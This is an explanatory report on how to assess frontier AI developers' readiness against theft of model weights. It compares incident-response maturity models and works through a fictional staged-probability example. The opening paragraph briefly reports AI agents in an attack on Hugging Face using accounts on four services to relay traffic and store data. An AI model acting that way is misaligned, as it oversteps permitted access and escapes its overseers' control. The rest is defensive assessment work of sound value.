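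Hugging Face, the target, eventually cut off the attack. Modal was one of several services involved. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that OpenAI counted four accounts on four services, and that the agents used one to relay their traffic and another to store data. In its July 28 update, OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners directly. That was 15 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so any provider that hadn't noticed on its own might have waited more than two weeks to hear. An assessor should ask each provider when it first learned that its service had been used, and from whom.

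Bubna's statement could also be true after a theft of weights. If a thief uses an engineer's valid password to copy a checkpoint from a rented server, nobody has broken into the provider's platform, and the provider's staff see what looks like a customer moving its own file. A developer that wants a warning about such a transfer has to tell the provider in advance where its checkpoints normally go and whom to call, at any hour, if one goes somewhere else.

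## How can the evidence be combined into one assessment?

An assessor has to turn a response plan, an exercise record, test results, a cloud contract and an audit report into one judgement. Security teams often do this with a maturity model, which grades how well developed an organisation's practices are. Four such models cover incident response: SIM3, which many European response teams use; a tool from CREST, a body that accredits security firms; the tiers of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0; and the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF).

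| Model | What the assessor scores | Who does the scoring | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM3 | More than 40 features of a response team, from 0 to 4 | The team itself, or an auditor for certification | Written, approved and audited documents |
| CREST tool | 15 steps from preparation to follow-up, from 1 to 5 | An internal or external assessor | Whatever the assessor requires for each step |
| NIST tiers | How rigorously the organisation manages cyber risk, from 1 to 4 | The organisation, whose leaders usually choose the tier to aim for | The organisation's own view of its practices |
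| CAF | 41 outcomes: achieved, not achieved or, for some, partially achieved | The organisation or an independent assessor | Lists of indicators, which an expert interprets |

### What earns a high score

Under SIM3, a team gets 0 for a feature nobody has thought about, 1 if people know about it but haven't written it down, and 2 if they have written it down informally. It gets 3 once the head of the team has approved the document, and 4 if someone more senior regularly checks it. *SIM3 v2 interim* (Stikvoort, Kossakowski and Maj, 2023) defines "regularly" as at least every two years. For detection, according to *SIM3* (Pyznar, 2019), the assessor asks whether the team has a process describing how it looks for incidents. A team could therefore score 3 for detection even if its approved process misses every theft.

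SIM3 scores a response team's authority separately from its responsibility. Stikvoort and colleagues call a large gap between the two "a recipe for malfunctioning". An analyst who has to judge alerts at night but can't stop a training run has such a gap.

CREST's *Cyber Security Incident Response High-level Maturity Assessment Tool* (2014) combines the steps into one overall score. The assessor can give some steps more weight and leave out any that don't apply. In the sample result, a manufacturer's overall score of 1.2 is close to its target of 1.6, even though it scores 1 against a target of 3 for taking action during an attack and 1 against 4 for recovery. It beats its target for communicating lessons afterwards. The response phase as a whole scores 0.8, although no step can score below 1, so it is hard to tell what the combined scores mean.

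The NIST tiers run from "Partial" to "Adaptive". NIST's (2024) guide to using them lets organisations rewrite the descriptions or create new ones. That makes the tiers reasonable for internal planning but nearly useless for comparing two developers, since each may define Tier 3 differently.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* comes closest to what is needed to assess readiness for weight theft. It has no total score, and a single bad indicator is normally enough to fail an outcome. For example, an organisation would normally fail the relevant outcomes if staff had security responsibilities without adequate authority, if alerts overwhelmed the people monitoring them, or if nobody knew how long to keep logs. The top rating for alerts requires regular tests that they fire "promptly and reliably", but the framework sets no time limit in minutes.

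Most security maturity models average their scores, according to *An Adaptable Maturity Strategy for Information Security* (2018). The paper instead proposes requiring a company to reach a minimum level on every control before moving up a stage. Under both this rule and the CAF's, high scores elsewhere can't make up for a serious weakness.

### Do high scorers fare better?

There is little evidence either way. In *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, Le (2026) reviewed 151 works and concluded that maturity comparisons between organisations can't yet be interpreted, because researchers lack validated measures of how well a response works. Le recommends pairing any maturity score with an independent measure of outcomes, and calls a score that correlates with nothing observable "a description of documentation, not of capability". Le selected the works by judgement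 and admits to covering detection and response times thinly. But Gekker and colleagues also leave basic questions to future research, including whether companies that score well have fewer incidents and whether different assessors reach the same result.

In the largest comparison, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched thousands of organisations' self-assessments with insurance claims. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that organisations that ran tabletop exercises and red-team tests consistently had better outcomes. This is only a correlation, and those organisations probably have better security in other ways too. The study also concerns the likelihood of a breach, not the speed of the response. Claims data would miss a developer that lost its weights without noticing, since it would never have filed a claim.

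Counting known breaches is a particularly poor way to check a score. S&P Global, a financial data and ratings company, found that companies disclosing at least one breach had higher average information-security scores than companies that said they had had none. Companies that didn't say either way scored lowest. This is probably because better monitoring finds more breaches and because openness itself earns marks. For theft of model weights, the result of an unannounced test is a much better outcome measure.

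### A worked example

The following example assesses a fictional developer using made-up figures. The assessor considers a theft contained in time if less than 10% of the checkpoint gets out.

| Stage | What counts as success | Score | Basis | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alert fires before the 10% limit | 0.8 | Alerts in 16 of 20 unannounced tests with a dummy checkpoint | Live test |
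| Triage | Someone opens the alert and recognises a possible theft | 0.7 | Staff judged 21 of 30 past alerts correctly | Real events, though none was a weight theft |
| Containment in time | The transfer stops before the 10% limit | 0.6 | Managers' estimate | Assertion |
| Usable records | Investigators can establish what left, when and through which account | 0.9 | Complete records for 18 of 20 past transfers | Audit |

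Each score is the chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded. In 1,000 attempted thefts, alerts would fire in 800, and staff would recognise 560 of those as possible thefts. They would stop 336 in time and have usable records for about 302. The chance that all four stages succeed is therefore

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30

The four scores average 0.75, but the developer would stop about one theft in three. Someone told that it was "75% ready" might assume it would stop three in four.

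The average hides the weakest stage because high scores on other stages make up for it. A developer with perfect scores for detection, triage and records but that never managed to cut a connection would also average 0.75, even though it would stop no thefts.

An average can also misdirect spending. Raising containment from 0.6 to 0.7 improves the average as much as raising the score for records from 0.9 to 1.0, but the first change would stop 56 more thefts in every 1,000 and the second would stop none.

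The multiplication is valid only if the assessor measures each stage on cases that passed the previous one. The triage score here comes from ordinary past alerts, and a theft that looks like a scheduled transfer could be harder to recognise. It would be better to run dummy thefts from the first copied byte to the investigator's report and count how many the company handles successfully at every stage. Even then, a small number of tests would leave a lot of doubt. For example, 16 alerts in 20 tests are compatible with a true detection rate from about 56% to 94%.

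In this calculation, the records score applies only to thefts that the developer stopped, but investigators would need records most for the other 664. The developer might learn of some of those thefts months later, when the logs are gone. An assessor should test this case separately, for example by asking for a full account of a transfer made 200 days ago.

### Weak evidence and missing evidence

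The developer's lowest score, for containment, also has the weakest evidence. It is clearer to leave the score alone, print the evidence grade beside it and show how much the overall result depends on it, because if the assessor reduced the score for weak evidence, readers couldn't tell a slow company from an untested one. The overall chance would be 15% if the true figure for containment were 0.3, and 40% if it were 0.8. The assessor can report "about 30%, but anywhere from 15% to 40% depending on an untested estimate", which also shows the developer what to test next.

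Suppose instead that the developer gives no figure for containment. If the assessor leaves that stage out of the average, the average rises from 0.75 to 0.80, so the developer gains by withholding its worst result. Leaving the stage out of the multiplication has the same problem, because it assumes that containment always works and raises the result to 50%. The assessor should enter "unknown" and report a chance between zero and 50%. A developer with an unknown stage shouldn't pass overall.

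The assessor should also record why evidence is missing. If nobody has run a test, the developer can run one. If the developer has results but won't show them even in confidence, that is a somewhat worse sign, because a company with good results has a reason to share them. The pattern in S&P Global's scores is only weak support for this, because a company that publishes little may score badly for that reason alone.

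### The same developer against other attackers

In the 20 detection tests, the testers used an engineer's account and made no effort to hide, so the scores measure detection of someone like a careless insider. All three rows are fictional.

| Attacker | Detection | Triage | Containment | Records | Average | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless insider | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 30% |
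| Criminal group | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 13% |
| State | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 2% |

Detection falls the most because a state can copy slowly, compress the file and imitate normal traffic. Records get worse because a skilled intruder deletes or alters logs. Containment changes less because a slow copy gives responders more time, although a state may have prepared a second route out. Between the top and bottom rows, the average falls by a little under half, while the chance of complete success falls by a factor of 15.

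These rows shouldn't be combined into one figure. If careless insiders made 95 of every 100 attempts and states made five, the combined figure would be about 29%. That is almost the same as the figure for insiders alone, even though a theft by a state might do far more harm.

The CAF lets a regulator set separate targets by choosing a "profile", a list of the outcomes an organisation must achieve to withstand attackers of a given capability. The UK government's *Introduction to the CAF* describes two such profiles for government systems, which officials developed by modelling likely attacks. For weight theft, a regulator could write one profile for each of RAND's classes of attacker.

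The bottom row would remain mostly guesswork for a real developer too, because commercial testers can't fully imitate a state attacker. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments run red-team tests using their own intelligence about attackers. Such tests would improve the evidence, but a developer would have to let a government team try to reach its most valuable files, and some may refuse.

### Would developers just train for the test?

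Once a score matters, companies have a reason to improve the score instead of their security. If assessors measured the share of alerts that staff opened within 15 minutes, analysts could open every alert on time and close it unread. Or the company could make its alert rules less sensitive so fewer alerts fired. Both would raise the score while making theft easier.

Unannounced tests are the best safeguard against faked results, because they measure whether the file got out, which is hard to fake if the assessor chooses the date, the route and the starting account. Gekker and colleagues would also rotate assessors and keep auditing separate from consulting, so that an assessor doesn't depend on the company for other work. As an example of more continuous oversight, they cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site.

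None of this removes the problem, because the control team inside the company has to know about a test, and its members' bonuses may depend on the result. The company could also write an alert rule that detects the dummy file and little else. Assessors can vary the file, but not everything about the test. Resident inspectors would be harder to fool, but after a few years they may become too sympathetic to the people they inspect.

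### What should be public?

Scores like these could help a thief, so they usually go in a confidential report with a public summary. The UK government already separates the two in GovAssure, its scheme for checking government systems against the CAF. A department assesses itself, then an independent assessor reviews the result. The 55-page template for that review, UK Government's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), is marked official-sensitive and includes a full table of risks and recommendations. Gekker and colleagues likewise propose security-cleared assessors and several tiers of disclosure, and they argue that a company shouldn't be able to use trade secrets to veto what assessors examine.

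A public summary for the fictional developer could describe the attacker that the tests imitated and report the number and date of the tests, the grade of evidence for each stage, and whether the developer met its target. It would leave out the routes, the alert rules and the individual scores.

But readers of such a summary have to trust the assessor and know what the target was. Only users who sign in can see GovAssure's two profiles, so an outsider who learned that a department had met its profile couldn't tell what it had achieved. There are also so few frontier developers that even a bare "not met" points attackers to the weakest one. If results were published only after repairs, there would need to be a deadline, or a company could keep its worst results secret by never fixing the faults.

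### When should a result expire?

SIM3-certified teams must renew their certification every three years, according to S-CURE and PRESECURE's *SIM3 Reference Model* (2015). That is too long for a frontier developer. A certificate issued in early 2024 would still be valid in late 2026. Gekker and colleagues report that AI systems solved fewer than 14% of real-world coding tasks in early 2024, and that the best solved more than 75% by late 2025. Attackers also write code, so a team's performance against the tools of 2024 is weak evidence of how it would handle today's.

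Results also go out of date at different speeds. A developer could reasonably treat a detection result as valid for three months, a timed decision drill for six months, and a check of its cloud contract for a year. Some events should make a result expire early, such as a move to a new cluster, a reorganisation of the security team or the release of a model that is much better at hacking. An expired result should count as missing evidence.

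The dates are still guesses, because a new attack tool can appear the day after a test. Full tests are also too expensive and disruptive to run every week, and automated replays only partly substitute for them.

A frontier developer could measure how quickly its results become outdated by having each new model, before release, attempt the dummy theft against the same defences the previous model faced. If detection fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the developer would know, before attackers could use the new model, that its old result no longer held. Such a test would need much stronger isolation than OpenAI had in July 2026, and it would not capture any advantage a state attacker gets from its own tools.
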